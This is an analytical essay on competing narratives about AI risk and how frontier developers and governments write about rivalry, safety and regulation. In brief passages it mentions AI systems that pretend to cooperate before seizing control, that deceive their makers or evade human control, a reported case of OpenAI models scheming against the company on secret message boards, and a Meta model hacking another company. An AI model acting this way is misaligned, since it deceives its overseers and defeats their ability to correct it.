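# Competing narratives about AI risk among developers, governments and safety communities

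## The main stories about AI risk and who tells them

A few accounts of what could go wrong recur in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). American officials and technology executives often describe a contest with China that the United States must not lose. Many AI safety researchers fear systems that no country could direct or stop. Civil-society groups point to discrimination, surveillance and job losses from AI already in use. A fourth group of writers regards AI as another digital technology that will spread slowly, within limits set by markets. Each group blames different actors and favors different policies. If rival companies and states came to believe the same account, they might compete less recklessly, or each might take it as support for what it already planned to do.

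Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for AI far beyond that level. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The safety community is the researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

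### Narratives, frames, imaginaries and securitisation

A narrative is an account that links a danger, its cause, those responsible and what should be done. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey from the safety community, contains a narrative with all four parts. It argues that nations and corporations feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive, that their haste leads them to neglect risks to everyone, and that policy should therefore reduce the dangers this competition creates.

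A frame is smaller than a narrative. It is the choice to stress one side of an issue in a single message. *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2017 Wired headline and a 2018 Wall Street Journal headline that both present AI as an "arms race". Such headlines describe AI as a contest between powers but leave out who started it and what anyone should do about it.

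A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely held picture of a desirable future that technology will bring. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies it to accounts of AI risk. One of the paper's examples is a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for national leadership, though each attached its own political and economic hopes to it. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in, in which a government that has invested and made promises needs the promised future to come about.

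Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In 2025 the American government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, and several large companies framed their responses in terms of national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats their responses as an example of how policy choices with several legitimate options turn into "binary questions of national survival".

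Speakers on AI call for different responses depending on whose survival they have in mind. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of one influential race text, follows the political scientist Nathan Sears in distinguishing speakers who securitise for the nation, and call for power and defence against other nations, from those who securitise for humanity, and call for collaboration and mutual restraint. In Sears's historical cases, the appeal to humanity tended to fail once leaders had treated a danger as a matter of national security.

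### The four narratives

The table summarizes the four narratives. "Pacing", in the second row, means limiting the speed of frontier development, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up.

| Narrative | Main danger | Who causes it | Who must act | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival builds advanced AI first | The rival, and domestic rules that slow one's own side | The national government, with its companies | Subsidies, lighter regulation, export controls |
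| Loss of control | AI systems that humans can no longer direct or stop | Developers who build faster than anyone learns to control the results, and the competition behind them | Governments jointly, and frontier developers | Pacing or prohibition, safety research, international agreements |
| Present harms | Bias, surveillance, job loss and exploited labour | Companies and public bodies that deploy AI | Legislators, regulators and affected communities | Binding rules, labour protection, corporate accountability |
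| Ordinary technology | The familiar ills of a new technology, such as accidents and inequality | People and organisations that use AI for their own ends | Existing institutions and regulators | Resilience, rules for particular uses, wide adoption |

The race narrative has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, AI brings economic growth and national power, and a country that falls behind loses some of both. The strong version adds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps in the strong version. AI systems take over AI research itself, so progress no longer depends on human researchers and begins to compound. Any gap between the leader and the rest then widens. The leader applies its AI to weapons, missile defence and cyberattack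 until it can disable an opponent's forces with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a much-quoted statement of this view, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

That argument also assumes that whoever builds ASI can keep it under control. People who tell the loss-of-control narrative reject this assumption but accept most of the rest, including that progress will be fast and ASI will be enormously powerful. Some picture a sudden takeover by a system that had only pretended to cooperate. Others picture people gradually handing over economic and political functions until nobody can take them back. Someone can therefore move between the strong race narrative and the loss-of-control narrative by changing their mind on one technical question, whether ASI can be controlled.

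Writers in the present-harms tradition object to both, largely because they think these stories draw attention away from current problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that those who treat superintelligence as inevitable rank it above democratic governance, planetary boundaries and corporate accountability. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects more concretely that governments convene taskforces on frontier AI while labour protections and limits on algorithmic surveillance rest on inadequate laws. Both arguments assume that attention is scarce, so concern about extinction reduces concern about wages or policing. Data on audiences and legislatures can help test that assumption.

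*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of the ordinary-technology narrative. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and argue that adoption sets the pace of social change. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now two years old, but the argument depends more on the lag than on any one number. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to bring inequality, job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power. They call catastrophic misalignment,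 in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

Amadori and colleagues instead identify three doctrines, "dominance", "extinction" and "replacement". The replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Their scheme sorts people by how powerful they expect AI to become and whether they think its makers will be able to control it. The four narratives sort people by who they think is to blame and who they think should act. This suits a study of competing narratives better, because two people with the same forecast can want opposite policies.

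### Who tells which story

None of the four belongs to a single group. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment whose red lines include biological and cyber weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the premises of the strong race narrative to make a case for cooperation. It argues that if ASI gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival state would see the project as a threat to its existence and might respond with sabotage or force. Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge between doctrines.

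Even the word "race" can mean more than one thing. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and one between two superpowers. This ambiguity is convenient for companies, because an executive who wants freedom to get ahead of domestic competitors can ask for it by citing competition with China.

In an August 2026 essay for the Internet Governance Project, internet governance scholar Milton Mueller describes two narratives about AI. In Narrative 1, the loss-of-control account, AI might escape human control and the world should slow down together. In Narrative 2, the race account, the United States should speed up alone. Mueller considers the two incompatible and finds it "weird" that many leading actors hold both.

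Mueller's main example is American policy in June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which praises the country's refusal to burden its AI industry with regulation. The order also asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Mueller finds the same contradiction in a July letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked for international tools to pace development. He treats the letter as Anthropic's position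 and contrasts it with the company's wish to deny China advanced chips, though he himself describes it as signed by employees.

He is right that the administration's actions conflicted, but it is less clear that the two narratives are strictly incompatible. A person can believe that control of ASI is uncertain, that a careless rival would make matters worse, and that the careful side should therefore lead and then use its lead to impose restraint. Aschenbrenner proposes roughly this, with America offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The position is consistent, but it fails if the rival refuses to wait for the offer, which is the objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. Mueller also observes that the race narrative, by linking AI to national security, encourages the state to review and license domestic models. A fear of losing can therefore produce controls as well as deregulation,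 so opposite policies are weak evidence that an actor holds opposite beliefs.

Mueller himself favours Narrative 3, in which AI is part of a global digital economy where Chinese and American firms depend on each other and market constraints apply as in any industry. He calls it "less ideological" and "neither polarized nor polarizing", but it fits the definition above as the other narratives do, with a danger (clumsy state intervention), a culprit and a remedy. It is close to the ordinary-technology account, though Narayanan and Kapoor worry far more about what markets do to workers and to equality. Mueller's scheme omits the present-harms narrative.

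### The story of a race and the race itself

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), a prize-winning conference paper by two Cambridge researchers, assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. Most later work depends on this distinction. The risks included cutting corners on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. The paper also considered how researchers should respond, and whether describing the rush to build AI in other ways could encourage collaboration.

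The separation matters because talk of a race can do damage even when nobody is racing. A minister who believes that a rival is racing may drop a safety rule even if the rival is not. If the rival speeds up in response, the belief becomes true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports this worry from a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays, whose contributors think the race framing's capacity to become self-fulfilling matters more than its accuracy. Rendall and colleagues think the narrative has already taken hold in the United States, where President Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They advise Washington to avoid provoking a race that does not yet fully exist.

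Others doubt that the story of a race can still be separated from the race itself. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race makes precaution and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", and that it had long been established in practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh later titled an essay on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, but Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which he accepts that a leader in AI could plausibly make its advantage permanent at some point. If so, part of the incentive to race comes from the technology, and changing how people talk about the race would not remove it.

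### Two hypotheses

The shared-danger hypothesis is that rivals will compete less if they come to accept the same account of a common danger. In game theory, this would mean moving from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, to an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. That shift could happen if both sides believed that even the winner would lose control of the AI it built, because they would no longer have a reason to want to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the *Triple Risk* paper, argues that racing serves no actor's interests, including the likely winner's, and that a state can influence whether its opponent races. Even on this view, agreement about the danger would not be enough to prevent a race, since each side would still have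 to believe that the other was holding back.

The same warning could instead feed the race, because telling a general that a technology could end the world also tells him how powerful it is. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations want to own it.

The absorption hypothesis goes further. It is that rival camps fit any new account into their old one, changing their words but not their conduct. People who believe in an AI race would hear a warning about superintelligence as a reason to get there first, and critics of the industry would hear it as advertising. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "entrenched camps" whose differences evidence is unlikely to settle. They also have a reason to resist a shared account themselves, because they think that uniting humanity against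 superintelligence would concentrate power and so worsen the risks they fear most. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to those who hold them. But they also report a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which they attribute in part to disappointed readers changing their minds. New accounts may therefore change the views of less committed people, even if committed camps absorb those accounts.

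Several kinds of evidence bear on these hypotheses, and each has limits. Company and government documents show which accounts these organizations endorse in public and whether the same warning is used to support opposite policies, but not what the people who wrote them privately believe. Records of meetings, funding and appointments can show how an idea got into a law, though seldom what the law would have been without it. News and opinion data show how far an account has spread among people who mostly don't decide the pace of AI development. Experiments that give randomly chosen groups different messages can establish cause and effect, though usually for a single frame and over a short time. Game models identify the conditions under which a shared belief would change a rival's choice, but not whether those conditions hold. Laboratory races involve real people, but the stakes are trivial.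 Earlier arms races had real stakes and real leaders, but there were few of them and much else changed at the same time. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development come closest to a direct test, because companies and governments that tell different stories had to respond to the same warnings within weeks of each other.

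## How developers write about risk, rivals and responsibility

### Seventy-five safety documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 documents from frontier developers to see what the companies mean by safety. They used market-share data to pick three companies with popular chatbots, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They then searched each company's website through Google for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results, and removed duplicates, broken pages, marketing and anything by outside writers. Since 25 results from each of three companies makes 75, they presumably replaced what they removed, though they do not describe how. The final 75 documents date from July 2025 or earlier and include 38 blog-style updates,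 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts make somebody's authority look natural. The first author drafted a list of codes, or labels for passages, from a random subset of the documents. The first two authors independently tried the codes on five more documents per company, revised them and repeated the process. The first author then coded the whole set. Some codes marked topics, such as developer responsibility, and others marked ways of speaking, such as metaphors or "cautious innovation".

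The main finding is that the companies readily accept responsibility, in the sense of duties for the future, but are vague about accountability, which the authors define as an obligation to explain and justify harm that AI has caused. OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The companies also assign some responsibility to users and governments. Google warns users against trusting a system more than it deserves and asks governments for guidance, and Anthropic urges governments to act promptly. The authors found little about who would face consequences when a model injures someone.

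Developers rely on internal committees for much of the oversight that outsiders might otherwise provide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company keep to its public mission. Anthropic wants legislation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advises governments not to change liability law until thorough research shows that it has failed. But Google concedes that some uses of AI could change society so much that letting companies set the standards would be undemocratic.

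The documents present the danger as large and urgent, listing risks from bias to bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. The companies respond with a cycle of testing, release, monitoring and revision. De and colleagues think the companies' emphasis on unpredictability leaves room for failure, because a company can then count a harm as a lesson learned. Anthropic compares its evaluations to flight tests of new aircraft and radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations, which is awkward for the companies because inspectors can close a nuclear power station.

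De and colleagues conclude that such language strengthens the companies' legitimacy and limits external oversight. The documents alone cannot establish this. Anthropic's request for surgical rules is consistent with wanting to escape regulation, but also with the reason Anthropic gives, that clumsy rules would discredit the necessary ones. Close reading cannot distinguish these motives or show effects, such as whether a legislator softened a bill after reading Google's advice. The authors acknowledge that they saw no internal documents, that their readings do not generalize, and that measuring how audiences respond would require surveys or experiments. They also had no comparison group, and hospitals and aircraft makers may write about shared responsibility in much the same way.

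Their sample excluded what executives publish under their own names, and those essays deal with rivals much more directly.

### Three essays on who should lead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects it to improve health greatly but sees no reason why it should favour democracy, because it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier, which helps autocrats. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to get it is an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation.

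The strategy begins with a coalition of democracies that secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition uses its AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supports the coalition, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries join, the holdouts become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain than competing. Amodei hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

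Most of the difficulty lies in the last step, which requires an adversary to join a hostile coalition. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that it might sabotage the coalition's project instead. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. The strategy also assumes that the coalition can control its AI, because Amodei was describing a world in which "everything goes right". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he turned to what could go wrong and called the arrival of such power a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". According to the technology news site The Decoder, his central demand in the essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That would limit how the coalition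 could threaten an adversary, but the adversary has no particular reason to trust that the coalition would comply.

Aschenbrenner had made a harder version of the case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition, whose equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that superintelligence would do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks China could still catch up by making adequate chips at home, building power stations faster than America does, and stealing algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories.

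Aschenbrenner wants America to use part of its lead to work on safety, unlike those who simply advocate racing. He argues that neither side in a tight race can risk slowing down. A two-year lead would let America delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would leave it no margin.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful" because both sides would have a strong incentive to cheat. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat could gain everything, and each side knows the other could too. His argument is weaker when he imagines a treaty-breaker starting a crash programme in secret, since earlier in the chapter he expects the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts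 of power, which no country could easily hide. A country might instead break out openly, using data centres it had built for permitted purposes, which would be harder for a treaty to prevent. Aschenbrenner also concedes that the incentives for first strikes would initially be "tremendous". Kannegieter (2024) objects to the forecast on which the whole case rests, AGI as soon as 2027, because its assumptions need more scrutiny.

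Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, starts from a different fear, that a few people, companies, governments or AI systems will hold superintelligence while everyone else goes without it. In *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on August 10, 2026, he argues that people's values conflict, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them, and safety has to come from a balance of power, as it does in democratic institutions. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that Meta should give superintelligence to as many people as possible.

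The lawyer example works because the two sides in court have similar tasks. In biology, one person with a pathogen can attack everyone, and everyone then needs a defence. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging this risk. He proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful examples emerge, which in a pandemic could be very late.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power that they can commit the great majority of it to people's own goals. By his own figures, this remedy also depends on everyone else quickly getting the same efficiency improvements as a self-improving AI system. He thinks such a system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. If the companies committed 95% of their computing power to people and left 5% to a system that became 100 times as efficient, that system would have the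 equivalent of 500 units of computing against everyone else's 95. Zuckerberg believes that competitors copy innovations within months, but in the scenario he fears, months might be too long.

The same essay contains a race narrative. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warns that a policy delaying American models by a month could put American leadership at risk. He wants faster construction, continued export controls on chips and fewer restrictions on training data. He also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can prepare defences without delaying a release. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, when it should be about controlling the systems. That objection was harder to dismiss because the essay appeared days after a Meta model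 had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

In the documents that De and colleagues collected, OpenAI defends its approach more by what it can learn from releasing models than by competition with rivals. The company argues that it cannot predict in a laboratory every way people will use or abuse a model, so it should release models gradually, improve them with what it learns, and give society time to adjust. One document calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected AI to advance in small steps saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a reckless gamble. This disagreement is central because learning from release works only if today's failures resemble future ones and are small enough to survive.

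### The argument for careful developers at the frontier

Zuckerberg writes that he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given reasons for building it. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, says that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact. Anthropic, in a statement quoted by the national-security publication Lawfare, calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

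The argument needs at least five premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. The careful developer will build it more safely than they would.
3. It could not do as much good from outside the frontier.
4. Its presence does not speed up the competition enough to cancel the benefit.
5. Competition does not wear its care away.

It is hard to deny that others will build powerful AI if only one company withdraws, since its rivals have the money and staff to continue. Amodei goes further, describing the basic development of AI as seemingly inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. But Anthropic is one of those forces, and if several careful developers each treat the others' work as something they cannot change, together they produce the inevitability that each of them cites. Tegmark describes a camp within the safety community that reasons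 that, because powerful AI is inevitable, its own group had better build it. The entente strategy is also hard to reconcile with inevitability, because if a coalition of governments can delay China by withholding chips, the same governments could delay developers at home. The claim that powerful AI will be built anyway is therefore much stronger for one company acting alone than for governments, or for all the companies acting together.

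There is little public evidence that careful developers build safer systems. The 75 documents describe tests, committees and thresholds, but they cannot show that these measures reduced the harm the models did. OpenAI claims a duty to humanity, yet Platformer wrote in August 2026 of revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. A less careful company might have done worse, or might never have noticed the scheming. Researchers would need comparable incident records from developers with different policies to settle the question.

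Some safety research requires the most capable models, since a dangerous ability may appear in them first. But researchers can get access to a model without building it. Zuckerberg's proposal to share unfinished models with the government implies that people who don't build frontier models could examine them usefully. Influence is a better reason to be at the frontier, although any ambitious company could give the same reason for wanting to win. A company with a leading model can set an example that competitors notice and legislators take seriously.

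The history of the argument suggests that careful developers can add to the competition. OpenAI's Charter made the case for having a careful developer at the cutting edge. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He then started Anthropic on much the same reasoning as the Charter's. It is uncertain how much Anthropic sped up the field, since Google and others were working on AI anyway. But if Zuckerberg is right that companies copy each other within months, every strong new competitor shortens the leader's lead, which Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety.

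Amodei and Aschenbrenner both take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and both conclude that their own side should build it first. The absorption hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because people who concluded that nobody should build such systems would not be running AI companies.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can weaken a careful developer's promises, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

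Under the old pledge, which fitted the loss-of-control narrative, the company would decide whether to stop based only on its safeguards. Under the new condition, inadequate safeguards are a reason to pause only if no rival is close behind. Anyone who accepts the frontier argument can defend this change, because a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead and makes nobody safer. A pledge that a company does not expect to keep may also do harm, by letting governments believe that the industry will stop itself.

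One objection is that the promise now fails when people would need it most. Aschenbrenner expects the greatest danger in a neck-and-neck race, where no developer has a significant lead. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the condition is met, since they cannot see what each company has in training. The change may also weaken the trust that an assurance game depends on, because a close rival now has less reason to hope that an unsafe model would make Anthropic stop.

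The magazine Transformer overstated the change when it called it *The end of voluntary pauses*, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training later that year. Anthropic also had not hidden that its approach might change. De and colleagues had already noted that the companies often describe safety as a process that never finishes, and they quote Anthropic calling its approach "still evolving". Such language lets a company correct its mistakes, but also withdraw a commitment without appearing to break it.

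### Marketing, regulatory capture or sincere belief

Critics attribute this kind of risk talk to self-interest in two ways. One is marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The other is regulatory capture, in which a large company asks for rules because it can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing" and asked for specific examples of how it affected products and strategy. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology*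 as a positioning statement that presents Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries publicly.

Aschenbrenner also had something to gain. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, notes that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay.

Optimistic accounts of AI can also serve a company's interests. In *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, the trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and no mention of the advertising business that pays for Meta's computers. If having an interest in a story proved that the teller was insincere, readers would have to disbelieve both the alarmed and the optimistic.

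There is some evidence for sincerity. Amodei gave up his position at OpenAI over the question of risk. Quartz calls him a billionaire, so the move paid off, but he could not have known it would. He also explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he says little about AI's benefits partly because executives who dwell on them sound like propagandists, though a marketing department might give the same advice. Both explanations can be true of one person, since someone who sincerely fears a technology may find that expressing that fear helps sell it.

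Developers' sincerity may matter less to rivals than to critics at home. A Chinese official could believe that the entente strategy is sincere and still see it as a plan to defeat China.

Several facts that critics cite are poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. Someone who believed in the entente strategy would sign the Pentagon contract, because the strategy calls for military superiority, even though the contract looks hypocritical in a company that warns about dangerous AI. Export controls on chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but supporting them also follows from Amodei's stated beliefs. Either a cynical company or a sincere one that accepted the frontier argument would drop the pledge to pause once keeping it hurt the business.

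More useful evidence would come from actions that require a company to sacrifice something and that only one of the explanations predicts. A company might hold back a finished, profitable model while its rivals sell theirs, even though no law or customer forces it to. It might campaign for rules that fall mainly on the largest developers, such as strict liability for serious harm with an exemption for small firms, which a company seeking regulatory capture would oppose. Google's caution about new liability rules and Anthropic's preference for narrowly targeted ones reveal little, since neither company gives up much by taking its position. Internal messages obtained by a court or legislature would also help if they showed executives worrying about the same things in private as in public.

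Zuckerberg writes that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors' power depends partly on his willingness to accept it. Outsiders will learn how much the arrangement constrains him when the board first refuses a launch he wants.

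## How governments write about risk and rivalry

Unlike executives, governments can enact the policies they recommend, so official texts about AI often come with orders. These orders can be a better guide to what a government fears than the speeches around them. The texts are easiest to compare on four points: the danger they describe, its cause, who is responsible, and the remedy.

### The United States before and after January 2025

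President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. It begins with harms from "irresponsible use" of AI, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and risks to national security. Most of these belong to the present-harms narrative. The loss-of-control narrative appears later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. For example, such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

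Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers of large AI models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The tests covered weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These reporting requirements gave officials no power to stop a model.

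The order also dealt with rivalry. Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. But he treated safeguards as part of leadership and promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

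President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's online copy of federal law (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Factba.se transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

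Vance saw regulation as the main danger and said it could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He blamed cautious governments, particularly in Europe, and large companies that were already ahead. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Critics of Anthropic make the same regulatory capture argument, but Vance used it against regulation in general. Governments cannot use the argument to decide whether a particular rule is needed, and big companies can also gain from having no rules. A month later, OpenAI warned American officials that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this passage as an example of companies repeating the government's language.

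Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them. He dismissed fears of mass unemployment, saying AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who worried about this missed the point.

In July the administration turned this outlook into a programme with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is titled "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies China as the opponent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the accompanying release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

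The plan directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It also orders a review of the previous administration's consumer-protection investigations for legal theories that burden AI innovation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which are part of the present-harms narrative, from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

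Fears about uncontrollable or dangerous models survived the change of government better than some other concerns about AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability (research into how models work inside), evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. The plan also has a section on research into controlling AI systems. The government still wanted to know what the most capable models could do, but the order that had required developers to report it was no longer in force.

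The plan is also vague about what the winner gets. It predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is the weak version of the race narrative, which doesn't require superintelligence. The plan identifies slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle to AI's potential, a point Narayanan and Kapoor might also make. Trump's foreword comes closer to the strong version when it calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

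The 2025 texts show how easily an agreed account of danger can be dropped when it rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke in a day. They don't show one government reinterpreting a warning to fit an older narrative, because a different president issued them.

### China's official texts and a Chinese critic of the race

In July 2017, well before Vance's speech, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also warned that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy and challenge ethical norms, and it wanted development to stay safe and controllable. The state was responsible for both promoting the technology and limiting its side effects.

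China's later proposals to other governments give a different account. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi announced in October 2023, China called for AI to always remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups and ideological lines that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and his government published an action plan for global governance. In these texts China describes unequal access as a danger alongside misuse, and places part of the blame on countries that restrict technology. Readers can recognize this as a reference to US export controls, even without the United States being named.

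China has an interest in this account because it wants the chips that those controls withhold. The call for human control could still be sincere, just as Anthropic's support for export controls could be. Documents written for foreign governments are poor evidence of whether it is, and domestic plans that assign money and targets show more about what Beijing intends.

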